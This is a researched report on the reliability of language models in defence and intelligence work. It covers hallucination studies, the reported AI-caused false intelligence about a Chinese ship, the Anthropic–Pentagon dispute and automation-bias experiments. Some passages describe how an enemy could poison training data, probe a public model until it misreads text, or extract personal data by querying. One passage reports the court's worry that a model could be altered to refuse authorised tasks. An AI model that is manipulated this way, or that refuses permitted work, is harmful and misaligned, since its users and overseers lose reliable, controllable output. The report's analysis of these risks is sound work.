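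Research supports the reply in part. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, a project with the US Army's research laboratory, used AI-generated aerial images to improve vehicle detection in new regions by 4 to 23% over ordinary training. The TNO team used an image-editing model to add camouflage to its training photographs, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9 and recovered a little under half of the drop caused by camouflage. But the score for multi-spectral camouflage fell from 75.4 to 70.9, apparently because the editing model had not learned what such camouflage looks like. Special tuning and more synthetic pictures raised that score to 79.8, but the overall score on camouflaged vehicles dropped to 64.9.

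Retraining also needs data that armies get only after the software has begun to fail, and someone has to label that data correctly. Investigators can often identify a wrecked tank, but it is much harder to establish whether a dead man was a fighter. Battlefield data will therefore probably improve how well the software recognises vehicles more than how well it judges people.

In the meantime, software could warn its users that conditions have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three free tools that check whether incoming pictures still resemble the training data. The tools differed in what they detected and in speed, which matters on a small drone with little computing power. A warning does not correct the software's output, but it tells an operator when to stop relying on the old test results.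 A model retrained overnight needs new tests, and the TNO scores suggest that testers should repeat the old conditions as well as the new one.

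## Why do critics want general-purpose language models kept out of defence and intelligence?

Critics object that general-purpose language models make things up, and that nobody can certify a tool without a fixed purpose. A vehicle detector has one job, so testers can collect pictures of vehicles and count its mistakes. But an intelligence unit can use the same language model to translate a phone call, summarise a hundred reports and draft a list of likely enemy positions, and the developer also sells it to banks and schools. Critics also warn that models built for the public expose armies to spying and sabotage, which would be a problem even if the models never made a mistake.

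### Why language models hallucinate

A language model first learns to predict the next word. This training makes it good at things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but many facts don't follow one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of birthdays, which a model can only memorise because nothing else about a person reveals the date. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

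The paper also proves that ordinary training leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Any model that writes can also be used for the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, and the proof shows that its error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the newly trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This matters for targeting because the people an army wants to identify are rarely famous. A shopkeeper in a border town, for example, may appear on only one web page.

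Developers then train the model further to give useful answers. This stage could teach it to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of getting a date right, guessing earns a tenth of a point on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so guessing is always the better strategy. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, which adds to the problem. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. With a penalty of nine points, guessing improves the average score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

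Khlaaf is partly right to call hallucinations "an inherent property of these models given their probabilistic nature". *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. But the proof does not establish how often errors occur, and a model can decline to answer. The same paper cites evidence that larger models can judge fairly well which of their own answers are right, an ability developers can build on.

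### Measurements from 2026

Recent tests put hallucination rates between 4% and 60%, largely because they count different things. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of difficult factual questions, the rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in late 2026, at 4%. If a model with that rate answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, it would give 16 wrong answers and mostly decline to answer the other 384.

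Models have improved quickly on this test. According to Artificial Analysis (2025), the best models in November 2025 scored slightly above zero, which means they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the top score was 54 out of 100, although the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

Long conversations on obscure subjects produce far more errors. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with follow-up questions, and checked whether the sources the models cited supported their claims. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated about 30% of the time, and about 60% without search. Errors became more common later in a conversation, as models built on their own earlier mistakes. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions,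 and newer models would probably do better.

Language models still make up some kinds of information hardly less often than before. Programmers download ready-made code, in units called packages, by name, and language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models, some of them small and cheap, and found that 3.6 to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The lowest rate was almost the same as the lowest from 2024.

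Developers' own figures are hard to interpret. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first published a hallucination rate of 4.2%, changed it to 2% within hours, and had restored 4.2% by the next day. Two Stanford researchers told her that OpenAI's technical document did not give the number of test questions.

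Khlaaf's statement that generative AI is often only about 50% accurate therefore fits the results of some tests but not others. None of these tests used intercepted calls or the slang of a particular militia, so an army can't infer from them what accuracy to expect.

### What retrieval and citations repair

Many products now use retrieval, which means they search a collection of documents and have the model answer from the results. This helps when the documents contain a fact the model lacks. But Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search finds nothing useful, the usual grading still rewards a guess.

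The model can also cite its sources, which lets a reader check them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citing a source that does not exist from citing a real one that does not support the claim. The first mistake is easy to catch because the link leads nowhere, but catching the second requires reading the source. In Christo's case, a summary might say that he praised an attack and link to a real post in which he mourned a cousin.

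The main problem now is that models cite real sources that don't support their claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models write research reports with citations in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the specific claim only 39 to 77% of the time. The method may overstate the problem, because it applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover.

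When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The quality of the links did not fall, so a reader who only glanced at the sources would not have noticed the decline. Models can also distort information as they pass it from one to the next, according to *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026).

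Retrieval also doesn't protect a model from false documents. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models in simulated environments and found that they consistently relied on testimony over what they had observed directly, which is dangerous in war because some of the testimony comes from the enemy.

### "Mind the Gap"

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) makes the fullest case for keeping commercial models out of military work. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. The paper covers foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks.

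The paper first argues that governments worry about the wrong danger. A 2023 order by President Biden required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. The fear was that a powerful model might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Almost no model reached the threshold at the time, and the threshold did not depend on whether an army was using a model to find targets.

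This claim is about policymakers' attention and does not depend on whether the models are accurate. The gap was real, since the amount of computing behind a model does not show what its buyer does with it. But a government can regulate both dangers, and the paper does not show that concern about one caused neglect of the other. Its evidence of harm is also indirect. Its main examples are Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy, three Israeli systems that it acknowledges are not foundation models. Two of its authors, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), gave a closer example about six months later in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, which cited reports that Israel used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications.

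Developers also train commercial models on personal data about ordinary people, some of it scraped from the web and some bought from data brokers. Attackers can recover pieces of this data by questioning a model, even without access to its internal workings, and the paper finds no reliable way to prevent this. It concludes that commercial models link data collected for advertising to the target lists of armies, including hostile ones.

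This privacy and security concern is in tension with the complaint about hallucination, because a model that reliably recalled where a shopkeeper lived would be more dangerous in an enemy's hands than one that made up an address. The paper also leaves open how much the models add, since a hostile intelligence service can buy or scrape the same data without them. In one of its examples, someone used smart glasses to identify strangers. A face-recognition service found web pages about each person, and a language model picked out the name and job. The model made the search quicker, but the personal data came from the web pages.

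Critics also argue that building military systems on the same commercial models the public uses gives an enemy more ways to attack. If an army uses a popular model to summarise social media posts, the enemy can try out wordings on the public version until it misreads one, and then post that text. The enemy can also plant material on websites that developers are likely to collect for training, or pay people who rate a model's answers to rate them badly. Military buyers normally require traceability (a record of where every component came from), but commercial developers cannot provide this for all their data and labour. The US Navy's chief information officer has written that commercial models are "not recommended for operational use cases".

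Attacks on a model are mainly a security problem, but they also make it less reliable, because an enemy can cause errors on a subject of its choosing. A low average error rate does not protect against such targeted errors. An army can reduce the risk by running the model on a closed network, where outsiders cannot query it, but anything planted in the training data would remain in the model.

The paper concludes that it may be necessary to insulate military systems and personal data from commercial models. Insulation would partly address the security concern, since an enemy would have no public version to practise on. It would do much less for reliability. The paper concedes that models built only for military use would remain inaccurate, and that attackers could still extract data from them by observing their outputs. Insulation might even increase errors, because language models learn much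 of their skill from huge amounts of general text, and a model trained without it would probably translate worse. Although its warnings are serious, the paper makes the cautious request that governments assess whether military-only models are feasible and more accurate.

### Certifying a model that has no fixed task

Khlaaf and Myers West base a separate objection on safety engineering, the discipline used to approve aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined environment. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no regulator certifies a "generic" vehicle for land, sea and air. A foundation model resembles that generic vehicle because it is not built for one specific use, and its scores on puzzles and exams do not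 establish that it can identify a target.

Somebody must also decide how safe a system has to be. Engineers express such limits as safety integrity levels. A protective function at the lowest level may fail 1 to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%. A translation tool that was wrong 4% of the time would reach only the lowest level, though the comparison is loose because the levels concern dangerous failures and most mistranslations are harmless. Khlaaf and Myers West want elected bodies to set the limits after public debate. They object that AI companies now set their own and use the term "safety case" for arguments about a model's general abilities.

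The objection rules out certifying a model for general use, but an army could still certify one for a single defined use. It could freeze one version of the model, restrict it to translating text messages in one dialect, and test it on thousands of such messages. Keeping to that use would be hard, because the model will respond to almost any request. An analyst who likes its translations may soon ask it what the sender was planning, which nobody has tested it for. The software around the model could block such questions, but the army would then lose much of the flexibility that made a general-purpose model attractive.

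### Cummings's proposal

Cummings proposes banning generative AI in weapons, whether the software runs on the weapon itself or controls it remotely. Her argument depends on how much judgment a task requires, which she divides into four levels. A drone needs skill to stay level and rules to keep within its assigned area. It needs knowledge when no rule fits the situation, and expertise when almost everything is uncertain. Ordinary automation handles skills and rules well, but she thinks developers mistake a language model's fluency for knowledge and expertise.

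Her example of expertise comes from the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq put up a sign in English identifying a plant as a baby milk factory, and the United States bombed the plant as a biological weapons site. Whoever chose the target had to consider what the plant had made before, whether Iraq could have converted it, and why the sign was in English. The case shows how hard such judgments are, but people still dispute whether the target was legitimate, so it doesn't show that humans make them well.

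Cummings does not expect anyone to eliminate hallucinations, so she would lift the ban once researchers could predict them. She gives the example of a self-driving car that sees obstacles that aren't there because of shadows in tunnels. If engineers knew about the problem, they could have the car brighten its headlights in tunnels. The low bluffing rates of late 2026 are progress towards her condition, because a model that declines to answer when it is unsure is in effect predicting its own errors, but the errors that remain still come without warning.

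Some of her other evidence is out of date. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, Cummings (2026) wrote in February that generative AI cannot reliably complete mathematical problems. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a demanding mathematics benchmark. In the same article, she calls generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons but favours strict governance and testing over outright bans, arguing that the AI in weapons is the same AI that runs home devices and plans aircraft routes. The two positions are compatible if she means only that banning all AI in weapons is impractical, but she does not repeat her call for a moratorium on the generative kind in this article.

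### The case for limited uses

Supporters of military language models can reply that, as with satellite images, often no human would otherwise examine the material. Suppose a unit intercepts 10,000 messages a day, of which 20 matter, and its analysts can read 500. If they choose at random, they will find one important message on average. If a model picks the 500 and includes only half of the important ones, they will find ten. Its mistakes do little harm, because analysts read every message it selects, and most of those it misses would have gone unread anyway. This argument holds when the model directs analysts to documents, but not when it summarises all 10,000 messages for a commander, because an invented sentence in the summary would reach him without anyone having read the originals.

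Models also hallucinate less when they work only from material they are given. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) had models look for findings in databases. It reported that most models never added anything the data did not support, and that the others did so in under 5% of findings on average. The test counted only true statements that the models had apparently recalled from memory, so it does not show how often they misread a number. Still, the result suggests that an army would run less risk by giving a model a file to analyse than by asking it what it knows about a person.

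Someone with enough time can check such work by reading the linked sources. Opening 40 links at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, which is reasonable for a weekly assessment, but an analyst deciding about Christo has only three minutes. Links also don't show what a summary has left out, such as a later message in which the sender called off the plan.

Armies can also tune a commercial model on classified data to teach it their vocabulary and the dialects they need. *Mind the Gap* accepts that models built for a single military task do better at it. Tuning teaches facts less reliably. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on new information first lowered a model's hallucination rate and later raised it. A tuned model also keeps any weaknesses of the commercial model it was built on, and it may reveal parts of the classified data to anyone who can question it.

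## What has happened where militaries used language models?

US armed forces and intelligence agencies went from experimenting with language models to relying on them in about two years. In May 2024 Microsoft announced it was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 for top-secret networks, though the government still had to accredit it for classified work, according to Fortune (2024). The Marine Corps and the Air Force were then testing such models in war games, planning and routine paperwork, while participants in Pentagon hackathons were finding biases and hallucinations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By the time the United States attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, commands around the world were using Claude, people familiar with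 the matter confirmed in The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

The Pentagon uses AI to write reports that Congress requires of it, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Congress relies on those reports to hold the military to account, and it is unclear how anyone checks them for accuracy. The same article describes how the consultancy KPMG withdrew a report on AI in business after a research group found AI-generated errors and false claims in its case studies.

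Groups other than armies also use these models in war. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using Claude to build software for tracking US naval positions from public information (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The material included ship and aircraft transponder codes and searches for commercial satellite images.

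### Claude's place in Maven

According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, Claude does not itself recommend targets, although early reports from the Iran war gave the impression that it was choosing them. The article describes Claude as an add-on to the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds. Maven's tools for combining data and assessing damage predate language models. Citing Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, the article explains that Claude helps to coordinate Maven's other programs, much like a sophisticated interface. For instance, an officer might type a request for every missile launcher seen near a certain port that week, and Claude would pass it to the right databases and detectors and combine the results.

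A Pentagon logistics programmer described its role as larger, telling the news site *Week in Worcester* that the department had integrated a "Claude-based system" with "many core operational decisions". Both descriptions could be true, because a system can be built around a language model that handles requests while other software does the analysis.

An interface can also cause mistakes. If Claude dropped a condition from the officer's request, such as the dates or an instruction to leave out protected buildings, the other programs would work correctly and still return the wrong list. Katrina Manson reported that Maven's daily targets rose fivefold after the system gained language models. Claude may have contributed to that rise, as may other improvements.

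### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 18, 2026) describes the best-documented failure so far. According to CNN, an intelligence report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

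An analyst at Special Operations Command had prepared the report. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), a detailed retelling of CNN's story, the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list) into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined it with public information and classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals), and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the finding into the standard format of an official intelligence report, and circulated it.

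Four anonymous sources told CNN that the military made plans to intercept the ship, according to passages reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely, discovered that the analyst had used AI, and found the mistake. The ship continued on its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

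One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The second remark is that person's guess about how China would have reacted. A boarding would very probably have caused a diplomatic crisis, but nobody can say whether it would have led to fighting.

CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or one made for the government. That distinction may not matter much. An official told CNN that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial one with government intelligence added, according to TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China*. Since the chatbot drew on classified databases, it was probably running on a government network, whoever built it. It is also unknown which officials found the error and what made them look.

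It is also unclear what kind of mistake the chatbot made. Headlines called it a hallucination, while CNN wrote that the chatbot "inaccurately identified" the material. The chatbot might have invented nuclear components that appeared nowhere in its sources. It might also have misread a real entry. For example, if the manifest listed high-strength aluminium tubes, which can be used in bicycle frames or in centrifuges for enriching uranium, the chatbot might have wrongly assumed they were for centrifuges, as a human analyst could. Or it might have attached an intercepted message about one ship to another. Only the first is clearly a hallucination, and each mistake would need a different remedy.

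The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's requests for comment. US Central Command, which is responsible for forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The account therefore rests only on CNN's anonymous sources, but they agree on the main points, and CNN stated what it could not establish.

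### How much the ship case proves

The case fits the critics' first two premises well, because the tool was wrong and the analyst did not notice. Defense One (2026) cites research from the Wharton business school, which found that people using language models spend less and less time checking the results, a form of automation bias. The second use of AI then made the error harder for others to see. Commanders are used to trusting reports in that format because, in the past, a person had to work through the evidence to write one. Software can now produce such reports without anyone doing that work.

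The finding was doubtful from the start because so few cargo ships carry nuclear components that even a very accurate chatbot would probably raise more false alarms than true ones. The finding was more likely to be correct if other intelligence had already cast suspicion on this ship, but either way it needed confirmation from a second source before anyone sent aircraft.

People did catch the mistake in time, as defenders of military AI can point out, and this counts against the strongest claims that human review is worthless. But the review came when aircraft were already flying, and it may have happened only because the stakes were so obvious. A plan to board a Chinese ship is likely to get much more attention from senior officers than a warehouse that is one of a thousand targets on a day's list. A boarding party can also open a container and see what is in it, which a missile crew can't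 do.

An error rate cannot be calculated from a single case, because nobody has published how many intelligence reports analysts write with AI. TechSpot notes that US officials told CNN the military had had other problems with hallucinations, but the officials did not say how many. News coverage is also likely to overrepresent mistakes that someone caught, since an undetected error would look like ordinary intelligence.

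The benefits are just as hard to count. In August 2026, a month before CNN's story, Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, said that faster intelligence work with AI was letting his forces carry out missions that would once have been impossible. He also warned that adversaries using simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). In the ship case, an analyst in his own command had circulated false information with no enemy involved.

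Part of the problem is organisational. According to Schuler, CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output. Analysts also reportedly face growing pressure to issue reports faster. Requiring every AI-assisted report to carry a label and links to the original intercepts and documents would take little effort. It might have led someone to question the ship report days earlier, though the requirement would help less if readers stopped opening the links.

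### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

While the Pentagon was expanding its use of Claude, it was arguing with Anthropic, Claude's maker, about what the model was fit for. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the later court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy for adopting military AI faster and directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that the company accept such a term by February 27.

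Anthropic refused on February 26. In a public statement, Amodei gave different reasons for the two prohibitions. He said that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. This is an unreliability argument, like those of Gary Marcus and Missy Cummings, and it could stop applying if models improved. His objection to mass surveillance would still apply, because a model that sifted everyone's messages and movements without error would make the surveillance more effective, and so more objectionable to anyone who thinks a democracy should not do it.

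President Donald Trump then declared that the federal government would stop using Anthropic's tools. Within hours, US forces were attacking Iran with the help of those tools, according to The Wall Street Journal. Desmarais (2026) reported in *AI on the battlefield* that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in Pentagon systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days.

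Replacing a model that quickly also creates a reliability risk. Whatever the Pentagon had learned about Claude's typical mistakes would be little help in predicting those of another company's model, since two models with the same average score can fail on different questions. If Claude is only an interface in Maven, engineers can probably replace it without rebuilding the rest of the system, but they would still need to test how the new model handles officers' requests.

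Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled one of the designations unlawful. She found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

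The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering all options, including further review. Unless a later ruling or settlement has changed this, the exclusion still stands in December 2026, even though another court has found the parallel designation illegal.

### What each side conceded about reliability

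Anthropic said that its own product was not good enough for one military job, and it lost a large contract by refusing to allow that use. The statement deserves some weight because of that loss, and because suppliers seldom say this about something a customer wants to be free to use. But Anthropic's reputation for caution also helps it sell its models, which is a reason not to treat the statement as purely a sacrifice.

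The concession covered only fully autonomous weapons and left Anthropic free to supply decision support, including Claude's work inside Maven. Heidy Khlaaf thinks this is the wrong place to draw the line because the separation is superficial in practice. If a model is too unreliable to act alone, its mistakes are also dangerous in decision support, unless the person approving its recommendations can catch them. Amodei's position therefore depends on human review working much better than Khlaaf believes it does.

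The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, and objected to a supplier deciding which purposes those were. That position did not require it to show that Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Its own policy still requires people to select all targets, according to Defense One's account of Maven, and its principles for responsible AI require systems to be reliable, traceable and governable. In practice, the two sides were closer on reliability than their dispute suggests. But the Pentagon can change its policy at any time, whereas it would have needed the supplier's agreement to drop a contract term.

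In court, the concern about reliability was that Claude might refuse to work when soldiers needed it. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that the model would not perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. This is a real concern for any army that depends on an outside company's software. It also lends some support to the critics, because a hidden change to the design would be much less of a threat if the Pentagon could easily inspect a model and see how it would behave. The judges had to decide whether the department had good enough grounds to see a supply-chain risk, and their ruling does not settle how often Claude is wrong.

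Neither of Anthropic's prohibitions would have prevented the ship report, because the analyst was doing ordinary intelligence work on a foreign vessel and people were in charge of every decision. Cummings's proposed ban on generative AI in the control or targeting of weapons might not have covered it either, because the analyst had asked about a cargo, not for a target.

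## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers usually catch a machine's mistake when they can plainly see the right answer. When the evidence is unclear, many people abandon a correct judgment because the machine gives a different answer. In the Chinese ship case, the analyst missed the chatbot's error, and other officials found it only when aircraft were already flying.

Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, such as accepting a civilian's name on a list of fighters, and errors of omission, such as failing to check whether a building is a clinic because the software has not marked it as one. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a civilian example of omission. In 2016, Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer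 from a bright sky, and the car crashed while its driver was watching a film.

A person who approves or rejects software's recommendations can correct the wrong ones but has little chance of noticing what the software left out. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI can narrow a commander's options long before the commander knows there was a choice. Researchers also know less about omissions, because experimenters usually plant wrong answers and count how many people accept them.

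### What makes people rely on a machine too much

In a 2010 review of the research, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people monitor automation badly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. They found the problem in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

The evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on machines is weaker than critics often assume. In theory, it should do so because hurried people have less mental effort to spare. But according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, some experiments found more reliance under time pressure and others found less. So the three minutes in Christo's story do not guarantee that the analyst will accept the score.

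Reviewers who approve recommendations over and over can stop checking them. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article, describes a radiation-therapy machine that kept stopping with unexplained error messages. Operators had to press P to proceed, and some did so dozens or hundreds of times a day. When the machine really malfunctioned, one operator restarted it several times and unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses. An officer who has approved 300 sound recommendations in one morning may approve the next one just as automatically.

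Screens can also hide how uncertain an answer is. Christo's score of seven looks the same whether it is based on years of records or on two misread Facebook posts. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer interviewed in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), said that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data, but that AI makes it much easier to feel confident and harder to see where the data came from.

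### Why a better tool makes its errors harder to catch

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they no longer practise.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita see signs of this in the crash of Air France flight 447. Inconsistent speed readings caused the autopilot to shut off, and the crew then stalled the aircraft. Stalls are rare because automation normally prevents them. A flurry of alerts made it very hard for the crew to understand what was wrong. Investigators and analysts asked whether years of dependable automation had eroded pilots' ability to fly without it.

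People also watch a system less closely once it has worked well. Shortly before Autopilot's first fatal US crash, Tesla's president tested the system and wrote that he had grown so comfortable that he missed his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people in experiments made significantly more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

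A more accurate tool can still be safer, even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose one tool makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 recommendations. Its reviewers stay alert because they see errors constantly, and they catch half of them, so 1,000 get through. A better tool makes only 100 errors in 10,000 recommendations, but its reviewers have come to expect right answers and catch just ten, so 90 get through. The better tool is far safer, although human review contributes almost nothing. But if the army cites that review as a reason to use the better tool on 12 times as many people, 1,080 errors would get through, more than with the worse tool.

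### Simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people would follow a machine's random advice. Participants played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds they saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, but told them only that it could be wrong. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

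The first experiment used 135 people from a university. They were right 72% of the time at first, but they changed 58% of the identifications the robot disagreed with, and their accuracy fell to 54%. In the second, 423 people online changed 67%, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Following the robot lowered accuracy because it disagreed at random. If people are right 72% of the time, about 72% of a machine's random disagreements with them are wrong.

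The participants could not have known this, since nobody told them how often they or the robot had been right. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Deferring to a more capable partner is sensible, so their mistake was mostly to assume that the robot was more capable. They also deferred mainly when they were unsure. In both experiments, people who changed their answer had initially rated their confidence at about 50 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept it.

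Real operators do not identify targets by remembering a symbol, and Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble military procedure. They call for tests with soldiers and police. The results apply most closely to reviewers who cannot check the evidence and have never learned how often the tool is right, such as analysts reading machine translations from a dialect they don't speak.

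### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as their own military's or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

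People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance was 25% for people with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about AI are the most overconfident in it.

The curve counts switches to both correct and wrong advice, so less switching does not necessarily mean better judgment. The differences are modest, and few participants were true experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. The experiment did not train participants, but it gives armies a reason to check whether a short introductory course makes soldiers trust AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad.

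### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. In the easier rounds, where the pictures showed enough to determine the answer, cadets switched their answers to match wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. These percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including those where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% and 18%.

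Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in training. The description made little difference to how often the young civilians switched.

Military education may explain the difference, but the researchers say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice rounds right against 52% for the civilians. The civilians' score was close to chance, so they had less reason to trust their own judgment. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before chatbots became familiar, and the cadets took it three years later.

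The study reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials, and concludes that distrust was far more common than overtrust. That figure is probably misleading. The researchers say they counted trials in which the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer, but their total of 516 is about what one would expect if they had counted every easier round in which a cadet got AI advice. If so, the 44% includes many trials in which a cadet kept a correct answer because the AI had agreed with it.

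### Soldiers who distrust the software

The largest experiment on military personnel contradicts the critics more directly. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve strikes when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

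Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias. He complains that legal scholars repeat the assumption that human reviewers rubber-stamp AI output so often that it "risks becoming conventional wisdom", but he stresses that the finding comes from a single study with clear limits.

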